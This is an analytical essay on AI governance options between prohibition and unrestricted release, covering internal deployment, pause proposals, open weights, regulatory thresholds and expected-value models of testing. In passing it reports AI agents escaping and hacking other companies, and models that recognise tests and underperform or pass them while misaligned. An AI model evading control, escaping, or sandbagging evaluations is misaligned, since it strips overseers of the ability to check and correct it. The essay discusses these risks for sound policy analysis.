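# Policy options between prohibiting and unrestrictedly deploying advanced AI

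## What lies between a ban and free release

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about how far the law should restrain the most capable AI systems. Some want to prohibit them, while others would let companies build what they like and release it to anyone. The policies in between allow some systems, forbid others and attach conditions to the rest. Most of the debate is about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of it is about superintelligence, future AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

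### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model starts with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁵. The developer then tests what the model can do and how it misbehaves. The company's own staff usually use the model before any customer does. Selected customers may get access next, and then the public, who send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Nobody can undo the publication of these "open weights".

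In practice, models do not always follow this order. Testing continues after release, and many models never reach the last stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among a developer's options.

A policy can act at any of these points, with different tools at each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which makes a cap on training comparatively easy to check. The paper also concedes that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so setting a cap means guessing what a model could do before it exists. Tests on the finished model give better evidence, but by then someone could steal it. While the model runs only on the developer's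 servers, the developer can filter requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are public, the state can still prosecute people who misuse them, but the copies stay in circulation.

Outsiders most easily overlook the stage when a company uses its own model internally. "Deployment" means putting a trained model to use, including by its maker. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the prediction that the most advanced systems will work first inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this differs from serving customers. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Internal use also generates none of the complaints,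 press coverage or outside research that a public product does, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

The work given to an internal model also matters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had by then reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI had set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". These are steps toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of everything later released to the public.

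Harm can also start before public release. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking loose within OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. All three campaign against superintelligence, and their account reflects that. Still, a rule that applies only from public release does not cover such events.

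According to Kwon and Casper, the laws and bills of 2025 treat internal use unevenly. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act expressly mention internal use, but they tie duties to undefined terms such as "extensively". Enforcement of the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply only when a company released a system externally.

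### The case for prohibition

People who favour prohibition base their case on the fact that manufacturers can recall a bad product, but there might be no second attempt if a superintelligent system escaped human control. They add that the rule has to bind everyone, because if one company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on.

The first widely known call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Published in March, it called on laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It proposed that developers use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. It cited human cloning and germline modification as technologies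 that society had already put on hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, refused to sign. He argued in TIME that the letter asked for too little because the danger lay in smarter-than-human AI, and nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds were.

The pause did not happen. The *Summary* of a later proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4.

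In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a narrower target and no fixed end date. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the institute has since counted about 134,000 names. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, told the institute that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is a fair reading of the conditions, though the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether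 they have been met.

The institute published a US poll alongside it. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, described the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which it does not support. The 64% figure is the one relevant to the Statement. A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would go further than either condition by making the ban permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

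In the most detailed version, Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4's scale, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing AI would stay in use. They acknowledge that the plan would forgo some of AI's benefits, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, and create some new openings for authoritarian power. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable, and that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

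The force of this argument depends on the 10% figure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so a majority put it lower. They also believe developers are not on track to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but acknowledge that their report does not fully defend this claim. A reader who accepts both the 10% figure and the claim about alignment will find most milder policies inadequate.

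### The case for unrestricted deployment

Competition between states is the argument with the most political weight. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a fuller case in 2023. He wanted companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they wished, and promised new medicines and help with the climate in return (Fortune, 2023). He also feared that large firms would use talk of AI risk to win a government-protected cartel (The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*).

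One argument for open weights is that they spread the benefits of advanced AI widely. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 and Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI also signed, argues that universities, start-ups and hospitals could adapt advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) draw on the history of open-source software, where Linux broke the dominance of Windows and students learned to program on free tools.

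Another argument for open weights concerns power. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, one of the letter's signatories. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. Whatever she types into ChatGPT or Claude passes through a company that a government can compel to hand over records, but if she runs a model on her own laptop, her text stays there. He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

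The difficulty, which the signatories of the open-weights letter concede, is that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified copies are hard to trace. The signatories reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more faults are found when many people can look for them. This works reasonably well for software, where a fault can be fixed within days of its discovery. Setting out Anthropic's position in July 2026, Amodei doubted that it applies to biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. He asked for "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", rather than a ban on open weights.

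Few people hold this extreme position without qualification. The letter's signatories object to "premature restrictions", which leaves room for timely ones, and Lambert and Xu think open models near the frontier are worth monitoring. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposes any system of official approval but wants product liability to discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The disagreement is mainly over whether developers should have to show that a model is safe before release, or injured parties should have to show afterwards that it was not.

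### Four questions that separate the policies in between

A policy may restrict training, a particular use, access to the model, publication of the weights, or the pace at which new models arrive. Two policies can both be called "regulation" without restricting any of the same things.

The policies differ in what triggers a restriction. Many rules use a threshold, a measured level at which they begin to apply. MIRI's threshold is an amount of computing, while Amodei's is a level of capability, which is closer to the danger but harder to measure. Under Sacks's approach, no restriction applies until somebody is harmed.

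The choice of how tightly to restrict a model may fall to its developer, a government agency, a court or a council of states. Each has different information and interests. A developer has the best information about its model and the most to gain from releasing it.

The options differ in what happens after a breach. Liability law makes the developer pay damages. An agency might impose fines or order a withdrawal. MIRI's draft starts with extra monitoring, escalates to the surrender of hardware and sanctions, and allows targeted military action against a site developing superintelligence as a last resort.

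### One model under five policies

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, which will take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Heron will be excellent at programming. It will also be able to break into corporate networks, and without safeguards (trained refusals and filters on requests) it will give substantial help to a biology student trying to make a dangerous virus. The table shows what would happen to Heron under five invented but typical policies.

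| Policy | Training | Use inside the company | Selected customers | Public, through servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | None | None | None | None |
| Licence before release | Free | Free | With a licence | With a licence and safeguards | Refused |
| Controlled access | Free | Free | Full version | Reduced version | Forbidden |
| Limit on pace | Within the limit | Restricted when building a successor | Free | Free | Free |
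| Free release | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

The ban stops Heron, which is fifty times the permitted scale, so hospitals and programmers lose whatever they would have gained from it. A ban worded like the Statement on Superintelligence would allow Heron because it is not superintelligent. Under free release, the company can post the weights as soon as training ends. Gladstein's dissident and the biology student would each get a private assistant, and anyone with modest skill could remove the model's refusals.

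Under a licensing system, an agency tests Heron, finds the hacking and virus problems, and allows the company to offer only the safeguarded version, run on its own servers. If someone later finds a jailbreak (a technique that gets around safeguards), the agency can order Heron offline. But the licence does not cover use inside the company, where engineers have been using the unrestricted version for months to build the next model.

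Controlled access gives vetted network defenders the full version of Heron, so they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Customers who abuse it lose their accounts. However, a small hospital that nobody thought to vet gets only the reduced version, and whoever chooses the customers gains considerable power.

The limit on pace covers the engineers' use of Heron, which the licence did not. A regulator could order the company to stop work on the successor if it moved too fast. But this policy does nothing about the virus, since Heron itself is still released without restriction. A government worried about both dangers would have to combine two of these policies and accept the drawbacks of both.

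### From licensing to pacing, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published an open letter calling for AI licensing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety testing. The Statement on Superintelligence and MIRI's draft followed in late 2025, and Executive Order 14409, on government review of new models, followed in June 2026. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for means to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By 20 November California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). By early December Amodei was proposing a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors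 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*).

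## When a conditional rule does better than either extreme

Testing Heron before release may serve people better than banning it or releasing it without restrictions, depending on how likely the model is to be unsafe, how much good or harm it could do, and how often the test is right. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

### A worked example

Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe. Releasing it brings a benefit B if it is safe and a harm H if it is not. A test costs c. It catches an unsafe system with probability s and passes a safe one with probability t. On average, the three policies have these values:

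- A ban is worth 0.
- Free release is worth (1 − p)B − pH.
- Release after a passed test is worth (1 − p)tB − p(1 − s)H − c.

If p = 0.1, B = 100, s = 0.9, t = 0.8 and c = 5, and the harm is 2,000, or twenty times the benefit, then 90 of every 100 systems are safe and 10 are unsafe. Free release gains 90 × 100 and loses 10 × 2,000, an average loss of 110 per system. The test passes 72 of the safe systems and one of the unsafe ones, for an average gain of 47 per system after the cost of testing. Testing does better even though it blocks 18 safe systems and only 9 unsafe ones.

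| Harm if unsafe (H) | Ban | Free release | Good test (s = 0.9) | Weak test (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 66 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −110 | 47 | −33 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −910 | −33 | −433 |

With the good test, testing is the best policy when H is between about 256 and 6,700. Below that range, unrestricted release is best because the test's fees and the benefits it blocks outweigh the harm it prevents. Above it, a ban is best because the one unsafe system in a hundred that gets through does more harm than all the safe ones do good. With the weak test, the range shrinks to between 460 and 1,340, so a ban is best at H = 2,000. The case for testing therefore depends on the quality of the test and the size of the worst harm, and an argument for it needs estimates of both.

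The example simplifies in two ways. It values a ban at 0, which is right only if everyone obeys it; if a rival releases the same system untested, the loss is 110, the same as under free release. It also ignores that a developer can choose who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a game in which a developer may give a new model to defenders before the public, which leaves attackers one generation behind. For each step from one model to the next, the analysis drew 150 sets of values for the uncertain inputs, and early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of them. The share was highest for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the largest jump in offensive ability, with a median head start of 12 rounds of the game. The benefit of early access comes from what defenders do with the head start, so it should be smaller for dangers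 that nobody can patch quickly.

### Preparing now and regulating later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should impose few restrictions on AI for now and spend heavily on building the ability to impose good ones. They make four assumptions: AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and competent institutions take years to build. If all four hold, they argue, almost any spending on preparation is justified, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

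Their list includes confidential reports to government, published safety policies, outside audits, whistleblower protections, better security against the theft of model weights, and higher pay for government experts. They would also let agencies define which models count as frontier models, since an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature. They think these measures would place little burden on developers. They say the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

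The worked example shows what such preparation could be worth. Suppose H is 2,000 and a government is equally likely to have the good test or the weak one, but doesn't know which. If it adopts the test without finding out, the average value is 7. If it finds out first, then uses the test if it is good and bans the system if the test is weak, the average rises to 23.5. The information is therefore worth 16.5, more than three times the cost of running the test.

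Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology and rarely repeal the laws they pass. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also take seriously the worry that officials with new powers will use them too early or against political enemies. They want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list.

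The plan is weakest in the period while governments prepare, when companies release models under little more than a duty to report. In the example, that is the best policy only if H is below about 256. Winter and Bullock mention that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that a company could probably have legally released such a model to the public without warning. They use this to argue for whistleblower protection, but it is also evidence that some harms had become too serious for a reporting regime to handle by April 2026, when their essay appeared.

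### Cooperation, advantage or moratorium

Governments also have to choose a strategy toward each other, and most proposals are one of three kinds. In cooperative development, many companies and states keep developing AI under shared rules and use it to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous abilities spread. In strategic advantage, one state or a small alliance tries to reach advanced AI first and keeps tight control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to do this through a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In a global moratorium, states jointly stop development above some level, perhaps only after an agreed warning sign.

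The choice among the three strategies depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be and how soon transformative AI arrives. If current alignment methods are nearly good enough and the technology is decades away, cooperative development looks best. It leaves time to build defences and correct mistakes, and a government that starts there can still switch to either of the other strategies. If the technology is only a few years away and alignment is moderately hard, shared rules may come too late, and the case for pursuing strategic advantage is stronger, especially where rivals refuse to cooperate. But a state that adopts this strategy too early risks starting the race it hoped to win. If alignment is close to impossible, it makes no difference who develops the technology first, and only a moratorium helps, unless researchers still have decades in which they might find a new approach.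 A very early arrival also favours a moratorium when alignment is easier, because societies would have had no time to prepare for misuse.

These rankings are judgements, since nobody has measured either variable, but they fit the worked example. Harder alignment raises p and probably lowers s, because a system that pursues the wrong goals may also behave well when tested. A shorter timeline leaves less time to improve the test. Strategic advantage has no counterpart in the example, which has only one decision-maker. Its appeal comes entirely from the fear that someone else will release first. A moratorium is also the hardest of the three to bring about, and one that slowed only the most careful developers could be worse than having no moratorium.

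### Making the harm smaller

Cooperative development relies partly on defences that would limit the damage from dangerous AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this should become central to managing AI's risks. They sort responses to AI on a chart whose two axes measure how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many AI chief executives are high on the first axis and low on the second. The researchers are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities, are in the same position. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them are in the opposite corner. The missing quadrant is for those who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and few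 people do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but want to ask next how they could become faster. This builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they rely less on keeping models from people who would misuse them and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse.

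Resilience lowers H, and that can change which policy is best. At H = 8,000, a ban beats the good test. If better defences halve the harm to 4,000, testing becomes the best policy, worth 27. If they cut it to 200, free release is best, worth 70 against 65 for testing. Such reductions are hard to achieve. The obstacles that delay benefits delay harms less. Clinical trials, for example, slow the arrival of a new drug, but nothing similar holds up a cyberattack.

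### Harm that nobody can undo

If an unsafe system could kill everyone, any finite value for H looks arbitrary. But if H is infinite, release is infinitely bad whenever the test can miss an unsafe system, so a ban is better whatever the benefits. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it settles the policy. Restricting AI in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. The benefits might also be infinite, if advanced AI prevented a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened.

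The first reply works against a national ban, but much less well against MIRI's proposal, which is meant to bind both China and the United States. The second reply undermines the calculation more than it supports release, because expected values can't rank the options when there are infinities on both sides. The remaining question is which policy leaves the lowest total chance of catastrophe, and that depends on facts about rival states and other dangers that the formula does not include.

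Testing alone can't easily justify a conditional rule when the possible harm is very large, even if it is finite. At H = 1,000,000, with the other numbers unchanged, testing beats a ban only if the test misses fewer than about one unsafe system in 1,500. To show that with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to run the test on roughly 4,500 systems known to be unsafe and catch every one, and no such collection exists. For harm on this scale, a conditional rule is justified only if there is some other reason to believe that p is tiny. Such a reason may exist for a model of modest ability but would be much harder to find for a superintelligence.

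Many harms are finite but irreversible. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, points out that prevention matters more when nobody can reverse the damage, as with a death or a manipulated election. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and with a general-purpose technology they may forbid too much. Responding afterwards lets them learn from real cases, but only once people have been harmed. According to the primer, a working system will probably need both prevention and response.

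### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this average to 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%.

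That figure is a break-even point for average lifespan among people alive today, and it does not show that the risk is acceptable. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a break-even risk of one in three. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out future generations and replaces what people want with a calculation of what would be good for them. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk. His guess is consistent with the US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

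In his more detailed models, Bostrom adds safety research that advances over time. He finds that in many cases the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so these models do not support free release either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes the same trade-off, in which waiting exposes people to other dangers for longer but gives researchers time to make the launch safer.

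One version of Bostrom's model adds tests. The decision-maker starts out believing that the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels, from 1% to 99%. The system is tested each time safety work cuts its risk by a fifth, and its probability of failing equals its remaining risk. The best policy is to let the results determine the launch date, launching early after passes and holding back after failures. All the inputs are assumptions, so the resulting dates deserve little confidence. The model's structure is more useful, because it shows that someone who counts every death from delay can still prefer a conditional rule.

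The delay also matters less for ordinary frontier models than for superintelligence. A few weeks of testing will seldom determine when patients get a new drug, because the drug must go through trials anyway. In the worked example, at H = 2,000, testing would still narrowly beat a ban even if the loss from testing rose tenfold, from 5 to 50.

### Acting without knowing the probabilities

Nobody can say what p is for a new frontier model, but at H = 2,000 a rule based on the good test is the best policy for any p between about 1.4% and 27%. People whose estimates of p differ by a factor of ten could therefore still agree on the rule. They would need to agree more closely on s, because with p at 10%, the test has to catch at least two thirds of unsafe systems to beat a ban.

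Of the two, s is harder to estimate. An evaluator can measure how often a test catches faults that researchers planted, but a dangerous system may have faults that nobody thought to plant. It may also recognise that it is being tested, and Haggstrom cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current systems are beginning to do this. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing, the average catch rate overstates how well the test detects them. This is a serious problem for the middle position, and more testing of the same kind will not solve it. Crude tests still have some value, though. Those in Bostrom's model cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they improve the outcome by identifying the systems that are clearly terrible.

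Uncertainty can also justify a slow start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that adoption should begin gradually and then speed up. When the potential damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly. But if harms come to light only through use, delaying adoption also delays learning about them. That favours an earlier release, provided that someone can reverse it, which is possible when a model runs only on the developer's own servers but not after its weights are published.

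Decision-makers can at least write down their guesses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open weights, recommends a memo that lists the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release, gives the evidence, and states what would reopen the decision. Writing the memo can reveal, for example, that withholding the weights mostly delays defenders, because attackers have substitutes.

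### Many releases

A risk that looks acceptable for one system adds up over many. In the worked example, each tested system has a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing anyway. If developers submit 20 such systems and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe system passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For 100 systems, it is about 63%.

Whether this is a reason to reject the conditional rule depends again on whether society can recover from the harm. If it can recover each time, the gains add up, and 20 systems at 47 each are worth 940. Regulators can also improve the test after the first failure. If society could not recover from even one failure, the total probability of failure matters instead. To keep that probability below 5% over 20 systems, the test would have to catch about 97% of unsafe systems instead of 90%, or developers would have to reduce the share of unsafe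 systems from 10% to about 2.6%.

Repeated attempts with the same system cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer keeps resubmitting an unsafe model without repairing it, and the test's errors are random. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator who permits retests therefore has to count the earlier failures as evidence and ask what the developer changed.

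## Deciding which systems the rules cover

A law on advanced AI has to state which models it covers in terms that a developer can check. It cannot just refer to "dangerous models", because nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it, and testing every model would be expensive and mostly pointless. Legislators therefore set a threshold on something measurable that they expect to rise with danger.

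### Training compute

The most common choice is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

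Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both this model and Heron, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

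The developer counts the operations, and can do so before training starts because it chooses N and D in advance. The EU requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Outsiders can roughly check the count from the hardware used. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the run above would occupy 16,000 chips for about 65 days.

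This count depends on the model's architecture. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should include only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold.

The larger problem is that compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model as good as the one in the example would then need 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 0.9 × 10²⁵ after two, which is below the European threshold. A regulator can lower the threshold to compensate, but it will then cover more and more ordinary models.

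Reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score, complicates the count further. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that RL now takes more compute on balance than pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. The formula above omits RL compute if D covers only the pretraining text. SB 53 counts later training, so an RL stage that used twice as much compute as pretraining would take the 400-billion-parameter model to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over California's threshold. But RL uses much of its compute to generate the model's attempts, and a regulator has to decide whether that counts as training.

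Developers can also use compute when someone runs the model. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, or 8 × 10¹¹ in the example. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that the frontier AI laws then being drafted in the United States, the EU, Britain and China mostly assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models. It also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Progress from pretraining has since sped up again, but the criticism of the laws still applies.

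Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous specialised models are. A small model trained on genetic sequences could be more useful to someone designing a virus than a far larger chatbot. The Biden administration tried to allow for this in its executive order on AI, since revoked, by setting the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

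### Company size and spending

Some laws also set a revenue threshold. SB 53 applies its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Accountants already audit revenue, so the figure is hard to dispute, and the threshold spares universities and small firms the paperwork. But revenue is the measure least related to how dangerous a model is. A new company with rich investors could train a model as capable as Heron before earning any revenue.

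A threshold on training cost tracks the model more closely but depends on the price of computing. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for computing. The run in the example takes about 25 million chip-hours, so the same run would cost $50 million at $2 an hour and $100 million at $4. Since computing tends to get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly capable models each year.

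One advantage of thresholds on companies is that they can cover everything a large developer does, including internal models it never releases and small experiments that add up to a better training method. They work best for deciding which organizations have the resources to comply with a requirement. A hospital that adapts an existing model should not have to file the same reports as a company that spends billions on training, even if their models score the same on a test.

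### Tested capability

A capability threshold is based on what a finished model can do. To set one, a regulator has to name the ability that causes concern, choose tasks that represent it, set a pass mark, and specify the test conditions. The conditions can strongly affect the result. A model that breaks into a simulated network in 10% of its attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so whether it crosses the threshold can depend on how many attempts the evaluators allow. The result can also depend on the tools and time available and on the evaluators' skill in drawing out the model's abilities.

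Chance also affects the results of a short test. If a test has 40 tasks and the threshold is half of them, a model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run will still fall short about one time in five.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies this method to hacking capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", to which the order's voluntary pre-release review applies. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials.

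Secrecy keeps developers from training a model on the test questions and keeps a list of useful attacks away from criminals. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. Under the order, agencies should share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and let them ask whether a model under development qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers dated 9 July, notes that the order does not define the category and gave agencies until 1 August to do so. The briefing warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

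The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so Heron, which can break into corporate networks, would probably qualify. A version that lacked this skill but could still help the biology student make a virus would not qualify. A government that relies on capability thresholds needs a separate test for each danger, and it has to anticipate each danger before it can test for it.

Capability tests also come late, when the developer has already paid for training and its staff may already be using the model. Evaluators can test unfinished versions, but those tests will miss abilities that appear only after further training. And because a model may detect a test and underperform, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

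### Pretraining loss and perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between compute and capability in November 2026. It is the model's average error in predicting text after pretraining. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every other word to be predicted. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and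 perplexity mean better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, the quality of prediction is what to track. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard.

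Pachocki also published figures that OpenAI had previously kept private. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI tests each model on the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. By the formula, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. He expects the next jump in abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, perhaps as early as 2027.

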